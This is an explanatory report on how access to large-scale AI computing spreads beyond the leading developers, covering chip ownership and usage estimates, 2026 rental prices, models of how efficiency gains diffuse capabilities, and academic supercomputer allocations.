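# How access to frontier computing spreads beyond the largest AI developers, and what defence spending contributes

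## What training a large model takes, and who holds the computers

The most capable AI models require enormous computing power, or compute, and a handful of companies control most of it. Smaller firms, universities and civilian users gain access to that power, or to what it produces, as hardware gets cheaper, cloud companies rent it out by the hour, governments build public supercomputers, and some developers publish finished models for anyone to run. Economists use the term diffusion for this spread from a technology's first holders to later users. Armed forces bought or built early versions of several technologies that civilians came to rely on, including the integrated circuit, the supercomputer and satellite positioning. Whether defence spending could help spread AI computing in the same way depends a good deal on who holds the computers now and what they need them for.

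### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error in each output, and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with new examples. A training run is this whole computation. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

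Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such operation is a FLOP, and a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. In Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a combined multiply-and-add counts as two, and the total covers later fine-tuning as well as the main run. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so one of them may have used more compute than Astra.

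AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual standard for comparison is the H100, which the American chip designer Nvidia launched in late 2022. Its rated peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a short and imprecise format that suits AI work. At that speed, one H100 would take about 15,000 years to do the arithmetic behind GPT-6 Astra, and finishing in 100 days would take some 55,000 of them. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips are sometimes idle until data arrives and some of the arithmetic needs slower, more precise formats.

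Clusters have grown to match. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, one of the largest known runs at the time, and by the end of that year had built a cluster of 100,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group whose estimates are the main public source on who has how much compute.)

The chips must sit close together partly because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes eleven chips, and training also needs working space several times larger than the model. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which pass intermediate results to one another at every step. To go faster, they also run many copies of the split model in parallel on different examples.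 After each step, the copies must combine their corrections to the parameters before any can continue.

Slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Inside a server, each H100 can exchange about 450 gigabytes per second in each direction with its neighbours, while a typical network link between servers carries about 50. Sending 810 gigabytes of corrections over a good household fibre line would take nearly two hours. A cluster completes the same step in seconds, and a large run has many thousands of steps. A thousand chips in separate offices therefore can't do the work of a thousand-chip cluster unless engineers redesign the training method so that the machines exchange data far less often.

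Inference is easier to distribute than training. One copy of a model fits on a modest number of chips and requests don't depend on each other, so a company can run copies at as many sites as it likes. Inference still used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, with the rest going to research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anyone who hopes to match a frontier developer needs compute for experiments too, so the FLOP count of the published model understates the total required.

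### Four things that access can mean

"Access to compute" covers at least four arrangements. An organisation can own machines, rent them, be granted time on them, or skip training and use a model that someone else trained.

An owner decides what runs and when, but pays up front for chips, buildings and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use power.

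A developer can train a model from scratch on rented computers, without building a data centre, for as long as the contract lasts. A small rental might be one chip for a few dollars an hour. In a much larger deal, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in SpaceX's data centres. Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX share-offering document that Willison (2026) quotes.

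Academic researchers can get computing time through a grant called an allocation. A researcher applies to a computing centre and, if reviewers select the proposal, receives a fixed number of hours on a shared machine. The time is usually free, but the machine is usually much smaller than a frontier developer's. The project also has to follow the programme's rules, and its jobs have to wait in a queue.

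Using somebody else's model requires the least hardware. The user can send requests to a model that the developer runs, in which case the developer sets the price and terms and can withdraw the service. Alternatively, the user can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and adjust. Neither option lets the user change what went into the original training run. A hospital that starts using a frontier model may benefit greatly and still be no closer to training one, so a claim that access is spreading means little unless it is clear which of these four arrangements is meant.

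### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI adds up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. The conversion, explained in *AI Chip Users* (2026), divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip can perform worse on a given job than its peak rate suggests.

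On this measure, five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as the hyperscalers, held 63% in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Another published version shows their share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the exact figures could be off by several points, but both versions show an increase. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies own just over 5% in total, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The remaining share, a little under a quarter, belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Elon Musk's AI company, governments, universities and all other firms.

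AI compute outside the five hyperscalers has probably grown a great deal since early 2024, even though its share of the world total fell from 37% to 29% over seven quarters. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held over those seven quarters, the total rose about eightfold and the compute outside the hyperscalers rose about sixfold. For anyone hoping to train a frontier model, however, the falling share matters more than the absolute growth, because the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising.

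No register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI has to estimate who owns them from financial data. It estimates how many chips of each type Nvidia has sold from the company's published revenue, its comments on which products are selling, and estimated prices. It then divides those chips among buyers using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. For custom chips, Epoch AI (2026) simply credits Google's to Google, Amazon's to Amazon and all of Huawei's to China. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant, but doubts that it reaches the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

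### Who uses them

Ownership of computers is a poor guide to who trains the leading models. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five developers used for research, training and inference, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Where most of it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
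| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres in Memphis |

The evidence behind these figures varies widely in quality. It is best for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from this capacity, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay for installation. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs roughly 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts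 but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1,210 H100s. Combining old and new chips gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI's fleet.

The range comes from running the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. These include a 10% chance that OpenAI's gigawatts refer to whole buildings, including cooling, in which case the fleet would be smaller. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by going rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their close agreement is decent evidence that the figure is about right.

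The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It is based on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo implies that Anthropic had around three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests this may be because Anthropic expanded late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. It also estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, built mainly for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then. Anthropic was also renting many other chips elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

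For the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the method works in the other direction, starting with the parent company's chips and estimating the laboratory's share. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which perhaps 3.4 million were operating. Its finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses how much of each half supports Google DeepMind and arrives at 46% overall, though the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. For Meta, it guesses how compute is split between frontier AI and the systems that select posts and advertisements, an input it describes as "vibe-sy". OpenAI's narrow lead over Google DeepMind in the table is therefore unreliable, and Google DeepMind could easily be ahead.

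The five developers' medians sum to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's running chips depends on how quickly buyers install what they buy. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running and they used 51%. The five developers therefore probably used under half, but these estimates don't support a stronger claim.

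The remaining computing power is already in use, so a newcomer has to outbid its current users. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but says it is probably used by smaller developers of language models and companies that run open-weight models for customers, and for recommendation systems and models for video, biology and robotics.

### Renting at the frontier

Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to its prospectus, as reported in Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). OpenAI will use a site under construction in New Mexico where Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*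 projects that the site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, nearly three times all the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025. SpaceX rents its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, which competes directly with SpaceX's own AI division.

Two of the leading developers have thus reached the frontier without owning the machines, but their experience also shows the risks of renting. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A week later, its third-quarter results showed that it had slipped to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs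 jumped in the third quarter*). Its spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, had reached about $895 billion. A university or start-up that rents compute faces the same risks with much less bargaining power.

Both companies are now trying to reduce this dependence. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease dedicated capacity from partners that will supply the sites, power and buildings. OpenAI made commitments in November 2026 about future campuses that it will own and operate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026).

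Since September, the newest evidence has been spending figures rather than new chip counts. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. The December 2025 table therefore probably understates Anthropic's current position, possibly by a lot.

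Both companies' compute has also been growing faster than the world's stock of chips. In a deliberately naive illustration by Epoch AI, the two together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would then hold 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI doubts that they could keep growing this fast once they had absorbed most of the supply. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry adds compute, and quadrupling it every year would mean more than doubling capital spending annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Well before that point, everyone else who rents compute would be competing with them for the remaining supply.

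## How falling costs and rented chips widen access

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper to reach every year. This helps smaller developers, but also the largest ones, who start with far more money. A follower can therefore reach levels of performance that it couldn't afford before and still not catch up with the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple mathematical framework that distinguishes these two outcomes.

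### The access effect and the performance effect

In the framework, a developer turns money into computation and then turns computation into performance. Let i be the number of dollars a developer spends on a training run, and b the number of operations those dollars buy. Then b = f_h(i), where the function f_h is hardware price performance. Let p be the performance of the finished AI model, such as its accuracy on a test. Then p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much performance a given number of operations yields. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

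p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues assume that a developer has enough training data and that, over time, the same money buys more computing operations and the same number of operations produces a better model.

If every dollar goes further than it did a year ago, a given level of performance costs less to reach, and some developers who couldn't afford it last year can afford it now. This is the access effect. The same budget also produces a better model, which is the performance effect. On a graph with spending along the bottom and performance up the side, the access effect is how far the curve moves to the left, and the performance effect is how far it moves up. Since both describe the same shift, any improvement that everyone shares helps the leader as well as the follower.

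Suppose a follower has $10 million to spend on training, a leader has $1 billion, and training efficiency triples every year. Next year, $10 million will train as good a model as $30 million does today. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where 10 million × 3^t = 1 billion. So 3^t = 100, and t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. But by then the leader's $1 billion will train as good a model as $100 billion would today. As long as both budgets stay the same, the follower remains 4.2 years behind, with one-hundredth of the leader's effective spending.

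For some purposes, a follower doesn't need to match the leading developers. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. Anyone who needed only that accuracy could then afford it, and it didn't matter to them that Google could do better.

### Growing budgets and performance ceilings

In practice the leaders' budgets have grown. Suppose the leader in the example doubles its spending every year while the follower still has $10 million. The follower still reaches the leader's present level in 4.2 years, because that depends only on its own budget and the rate of efficiency gains. But by then the leader is spending about $18 billion, 1,800 times as much as the follower. The delay also grows. After ten years, the follower can train a model as good as the one the leader had after about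 three and a half, which puts it nearly six and a half years behind. Doubling is a modest assumption, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both been increasing their spending on compute faster than that.

A ceiling on performance lets the follower catch up with the leader. Suppose no model can do a certain task better than one that would cost $10 billion to train today. If budgets stay constant, the leader reaches that ceiling in 2.1 years and the follower in 6.3 years. After that, the two perform equally well on that task, however much more the leader spends.

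Performance ceilings can be technical or practical. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so they have almost no room to improve. A voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands gets no more useful when its underlying model learns rarer words. There is less evidence of ceilings for general-purpose models. Pilz and colleagues cite research that found a hard technical limit only in a simplified experiment and suggested that most applications were still far from one.

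Even when rivals' models perform just as well, a leading developer may keep its customers because they have built their work around its products. A small advantage in performance can also be worth a lot when people use models against each other, as in financial trading or litigation.

The framework also assumes that every developer has the same f_a and f_h, which Pilz and colleagues point out is increasingly untrue. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers get unpublished methods late, through leaks, departing staff or independent rediscovery. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and their internal teams probably pay less to use them than outside customers pay to rent them. In both cases the follower's curve sits below the leader's, so the real gap is wider than the difference in budgets alone would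 produce.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

In their working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that the gap between large and small budgets will eventually shrink even without a ceiling. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises the paper in a research brief, *AI* (2026).

The argument concerns a measure called loss. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text, and its loss is high if it gives the actual next word a low probability. More training compute lowers the loss, but each further increase lowers it by less. Researchers have found fairly regular formulas for this relationship, known as scaling laws.

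Gundlach and his co-authors compare two language models that learn from the same kind of data. Both start with a training budget of $1,000. The "meek" model's budget stays there, while the other's grows 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. At first, the model with the growing budget pulls ahead. Later, it runs into diminishing returns while the meek model is still making large gains, so the difference in loss narrows.

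A simplified version of the calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that efficiency rises fourfold a year for both, and that every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the avoidable error, meaning the part of the loss that more compute can remove. (The 30% is only an illustration.)

| Year | Growing budget | Avoidable error left, constant $1,000 budget | Avoidable error left, growing budget | Difference |
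|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | $13,000 | 65 | 44 | 21 |
| 4 | $168,000 | 42 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 | $366 million | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The difference in loss peaks a little after year three and has more than halved by year ten, although by then one developer is spending 366,000 times as much as the other. The mathematics is sound, and the result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. It is harder to tell whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness.

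There are good reasons to doubt it. In the table, the difference in avoidable error between the two models shrinks after year four, but the ratio keeps growing. The meek model has about 1.5 times as much avoidable error as its rival in year two and about seven times as much in year ten. The ratio may matter more if errors build up over a long task, such as writing and testing a large program. Pilz and colleagues also note that abilities can appear quite suddenly as performance improves, so one model may have an ability that another with a similar loss lacks.

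Gundlach and his co-authors have a partial reply. As the losses converge, a reader needs longer and longer samples of text to tell the two models apart, so users should find the difference increasingly hard to notice. This argument seems most convincing for short, ordinary requests.

Their evidence from products is weaker than their theory. They found that the scores of commercial models with fixed running budgets were converging quickly on a public leaderboard, but the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy calls these data suggestive and sparse. Scores on any test also converge once several models get nearly everything right. This happened on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and the brief acknowledges that the convergence may reflect the test's limits more than the models' general ability.

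The theory also assumes that models learn by imitating a fixed body of data. The researchers are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from synthetic data or from examples chosen during training, since such models could acquire skills that no human text contains. This is a large exception, because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. The researchers also say that convergence may fail in competitive games, at least until players approach perfect play.

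If two developers have equally good models, the one with more chips may still get far more work done, because it can run more copies or faster ones. The "Meek Models" argument gives good reason to expect cheap models to become good enough for many fixed tasks, but much weaker reason to expect a small developer to match the frontier.

### How quickly the two kinds of efficiency are improving

The best recent measurement of hardware progress comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which Neil Thompson also co-wrote. The researchers fitted exponential curves to the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) released up to 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose by 62.3% a year. Release prices rose by 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar rose more slowly,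 by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years.

Epoch AI uses a lower figure, about 30% a year. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues looked only at Nvidia's data-centre products and counted the specialised circuits for AI arithmetic that Nvidia introduced in 2017. They say some earlier studies included many rarely used devices and handled those circuits differently. Hardware support for 16-bit numbers, followed by the specialised circuits, raised speed on those numbers about tenfold. Designers can make that kind of change only once, so future improvement may be slower than the long-run average suggests.

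Memory has improved much more slowly. The amount of memory per dollar grew by about 9% a year and the speed at which chips can read it by about 8%. Large models need a lot of memory, so their developers gain less than the headline 40.8%. The study also uses theoretical peak speeds and launch prices for Nvidia's chips, and a launch price can differ a lot from what a customer pays to use a chip for an hour.

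Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are older. Pilz and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, the MIT researchers rely on a 2024 estimate that better algorithms double effective compute every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Recent progress could be faster or slower, but leading developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to be sure.

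Multiplying 2.8 by the hardware gain of 1.41 gives an overall improvement of about fourfold a year. At that rate, the follower with $10 million would reach the leader's present level in 3.3 years instead of 4.2. With hardware gains alone, it would take 13.5 years. Most of the improvement in access therefore comes from algorithms, and how soon followers benefit depends largely on whether they can learn the leaders' methods. A university group that works only from published research could take anywhere between 3.3 and 13.5 years.

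The costs above are for training, which a developer pays for once per model. Running a model costs money with every request, and this cost is usually measured per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from a firm that tracks compute prices, estimates that a customer can run open-weight models on rented chips for $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output. That estimate assumes the chips are always busy, so a small firm whose chips are busy a tenth of the time would pay about ten times as much, or $1.20 to $3.50.

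Cheap tokens don't help someone who wants to train a new model, and token prices don't necessarily follow chip prices. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026.

### What a small buyer can rent

The terms on which a small developer can rent chips vary a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from a research firm that surveys over 100 buyers and sellers of rented chips every month, divides the market by length of commitment. (The firm also helps to arrange rentals and sells price data. This gives it an unusually close view of the market, but also a stake in it.)

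The shortest commitment is on-demand rental, where a customer pays only while a machine is running. This suits experiments, small training runs and adjustments to existing models. Cloud companies also sell spare capacity as "spot" rentals, which they can usually take back at short notice, so customers training a model this way must save its progress often. On-demand prices rarely change, and when demand rises, a provider tends to run out of chips before it raises the price.

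Under a reserved contract, typically for three months to three years, the provider guarantees the chips for the whole term. The guarantee matters for a serious training run, which needs many connected chips at the same time. The hourly price is lower than on demand, but the customer usually pays around 25% in advance and pays for idle hours. In December 2025, an H100 cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand and $1.45 to $2.00 on a one-year contract, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At the midpoints of those ranges, the contract was cheaper only for a customer who would use the chip at least two-thirds of the time. Many university groups and start-ups work in bursts and would struggle to use a chip that much.

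AI developers dominate the longest contracts, which run for four or five years and cover clusters drawing 50 or 100 megawatts or more. A 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The cloud company can use such a contract to borrow the money to build, and the customer often has a say in the design. New capacity therefore tends to be built to suit the biggest customers. A start-up that rents 64 chips doesn't help the cloud company borrow, and has to rent whatever capacity is left.

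AI capacity is much more expensive on short contracts than on long ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, October 2026) compared the annual price of a megawatt under contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave, a cloud company, charged about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. Another provider, IREN, charged over $20 million on three-year contracts, and five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. A megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the price per chip-hour was very roughly $9.50 on the shortest contracts and $2.30 to $4.50 on the five-year ones. Some of the difference may reflect when the contracts were signed, since prices rose sharply in 2026. Even so, a buyer who can't commit to five years of payments may pay two to four times as much for the same computation.

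### Why rents rose in 2026

H100 rents fell for most of the chip's first three years on the market. A one-year contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025. SemiAnalysis' one-year index then rose 38%, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer and more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Epoch AI put the increase in rents that spring at about 30%.

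Prices alone understate how hard it became to find chips. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. When it looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half the providers it asked had none. Some large cloud companies had stopped renting out single servers, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. The shortage did not show in SemiAnalysis's composite index, which blends many kinds of price and stood at $2.82 in January and $2.80 in March.

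One cause was higher demand, which SemiAnalysis attributes to software agents, image and video generation, and the growing use of open-weight models. Agents work through long tasks in many steps and use far more computation than a chatbot does to answer a question. Supply also tightened as the contract prices of some memory chips rose to four or five times their level of a year before, server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters. Frontier developers also renewed their existing contracts, so H100s that smaller customers had expected to become available when those contracts ended never returned to the market.

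The frontier developers were also taking over whole sites. SpaceX, for example, has leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, the deal also covers part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. That would be about $5.70 an hour for each of Colossus 1's 300,000 H100-equivalents if the price covered that site alone. The true rate is lower because the price includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI still suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

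This lease moved chips from one frontier developer to another, so it took nothing directly from small renters, but it meant SpaceX could no longer offer them the site. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the tight supply. That is plausible given how fast they were growing, but nobody has measured how much of the increase in rents they caused.

In Epoch AI's illustration of where this could lead, the two companies' share of the world's compute rises from 20% to about 80% in five years. Everyone else's combined compute would still grow almost 50-fold, because the world total would triple every year. But its annual growth would slow from 2.75-fold in the first year to about 1.3-fold in the fifth. Small renters might therefore notice little for several years and then find supply growing much more slowly.

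By autumn, the cost of renting an H100 was less clear. In *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) reported for a Korean news site that H100 rents on Ornn's index had reached $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). On 28 November, the H100 rented for $2.95 on another index, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These measures aren't strictly comparable with each other or with the one-year contract prices, but together they suggest that an H100 cost a little under $3 an hour in late 2026. At $2.74 an hour, $10 million pays for 1,000 H100s for five months.

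In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Brokers said that some AI start-ups had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent out the surplus, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Anthropic had returned some chips to SpaceX, whose rent for Blackwell chips fell from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh adds that American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad may free up more capacity. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had judged that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. A few weeks of lower prices don't refute that, especially as the H100 index was still rising in the last week of November. But if the excess lasts, small buyers may find it easier to rent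 chips in 2027.

### What higher rents do to the framework

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the number of operations a dollar bought on a one-year H100 rental contract fell by 28%, whereas the framework assumes that it rises each year. If algorithms improved at their earlier pace, they raised effective compute by about 54% over the same five months. Access would then still have widened, but a dollar would have bought only about 12% more effective compute, compared with 78% more if hardware had also kept getting cheaper at its long-run rate.

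Switching to a newer chip didn't reliably solve the problem. On Ornn's index in September, Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100. If it does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, as the closely related GB200 does, computation was cheaper on the B200 at that price. But on the index that EconoTimes quoted in November, the B200 cost $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as an H100, which made its computation more expensive. The two indices may not measure quite the same thing, and the B200 also has much more memory, which can justify a higher price for large models. Chip designers had improved hardware price performance, but sellers kept much of the gain because so many customers were competing for the chips.

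Rents should eventually come down again if chip makers and data-centre builders catch up with demand, since the underlying cost of computation is still falling. A more lasting problem for small developers may be that price performance depends on the buyer. If the follower in the worked example pays two to four times as much for each operation because it can't sign a five-year contract, a 100-fold gap in budgets becomes a 200- to 400-fold gap in computing power. With efficiency tripling every year, the follower then needs 4.8 to 5.5 years to reach the leader's present level, instead of 4.2.

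## Public supercomputers and what universities can do with them

University researchers can avoid the rental market if a public computing centre gives them time on its machines. The government pays for the hardware, so a laboratory doesn't have to outbid a frontier developer or commit to five years of payments, but it does have to share the machines with other users. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) runs some of the largest academic machines in the United States. Its director, Stanzione (2026), reports in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* that it serves about 3,000 projects and 40,000 users a year.

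### From proposal to award

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, provides much of the money for university supercomputers in the United States. Its office for research computing spent $249 million on about 380 award actions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to an NSF presentation (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure every two or three days. NSF pays for its largest machine from a separate construction account, and the Department of Energy, state governments and philanthropists fund other machines.

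Most researchers receive none of this money and instead apply for computing time. One place they can apply is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main American programme for academic AI projects. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules as they stood in January 2026. The project must involve AI, and everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Universities and non-profits of any size can apply, and some companies may qualify. Team members don't have to be American citizens, except on a few machines. They must make their results openly available.

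In a proposal of under three pages, applicants explain their scientific goal, calculate how many hours and how much storage they need, and describe the team. At least two reviewers consider whether the project fits the programme's priorities, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team has the right experience and is ready to start. A committee with a member from every computing provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and can change the amount of time or the machine. Applicants hear within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants have to use the whole award within 12 months.

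Reviewers also look for evidence that the team has worked at a similar scale before, which is difficult for newcomers who have never had access to a large machine. NAIRR now offers them a start-up award of up to three months on one system, with a decision in two weeks, so they can run tests and measure how much computing time a full project would need.

Awards are small by commercial standards. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on TACC's Lonestar system, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. TACC normally counts hours on a whole server, so this would cover one server for seven months or 16 servers for 13 days. Renting 1,000 H100s for five months costs about $10 million at late-2026 prices and provides 3.6 million chip-hours. Even if every server had eight chips, Baker's award would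 be about 1% of that.

### Why shared machines suit small experiments

Once researchers have an allocation, they submit each piece of work as a job, stating how many servers, or nodes, it needs and for how long. The job waits in a queue until a scheduling program assigns it servers. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) gives the limits for Horizon, the centre's newest and largest machine, which has four AI chips in each node. An ordinary job can use up to 64 nodes and a large one up to 256 (1,024 chips), but no job can run for more than 48 hours. The scheduler tends to favour people who haven't run anything recently.

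These rules work well for a doctoral student who wants to compare ten versions of a training method on a few chips each. The jobs don't depend on one another, so the scheduler can run them in any order as chips become free. Horizon also has a queue for jobs that need only one to three chips.

A long training run is much more awkward, because it has to stop at least every 48 hours. Before each stop, the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume, and the next job starts from there. TACC tells users they can chain jobs this way for as long as they need. That is technically possible, but each job has to wait for enough free nodes, and a team that has just used a quarter of the machine for two days gets lower priority than a team that has used nothing.

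The chain also uses up the allocation. One job of the maximum size and length takes about 49,000 chip-hours. Even at the chips' theoretical peak speed on 8-bit numbers, it would perform only about 9 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The applicants would have had to justify all those hours in advance, although nobody developing a new model knows how many experiments will fail before one works.

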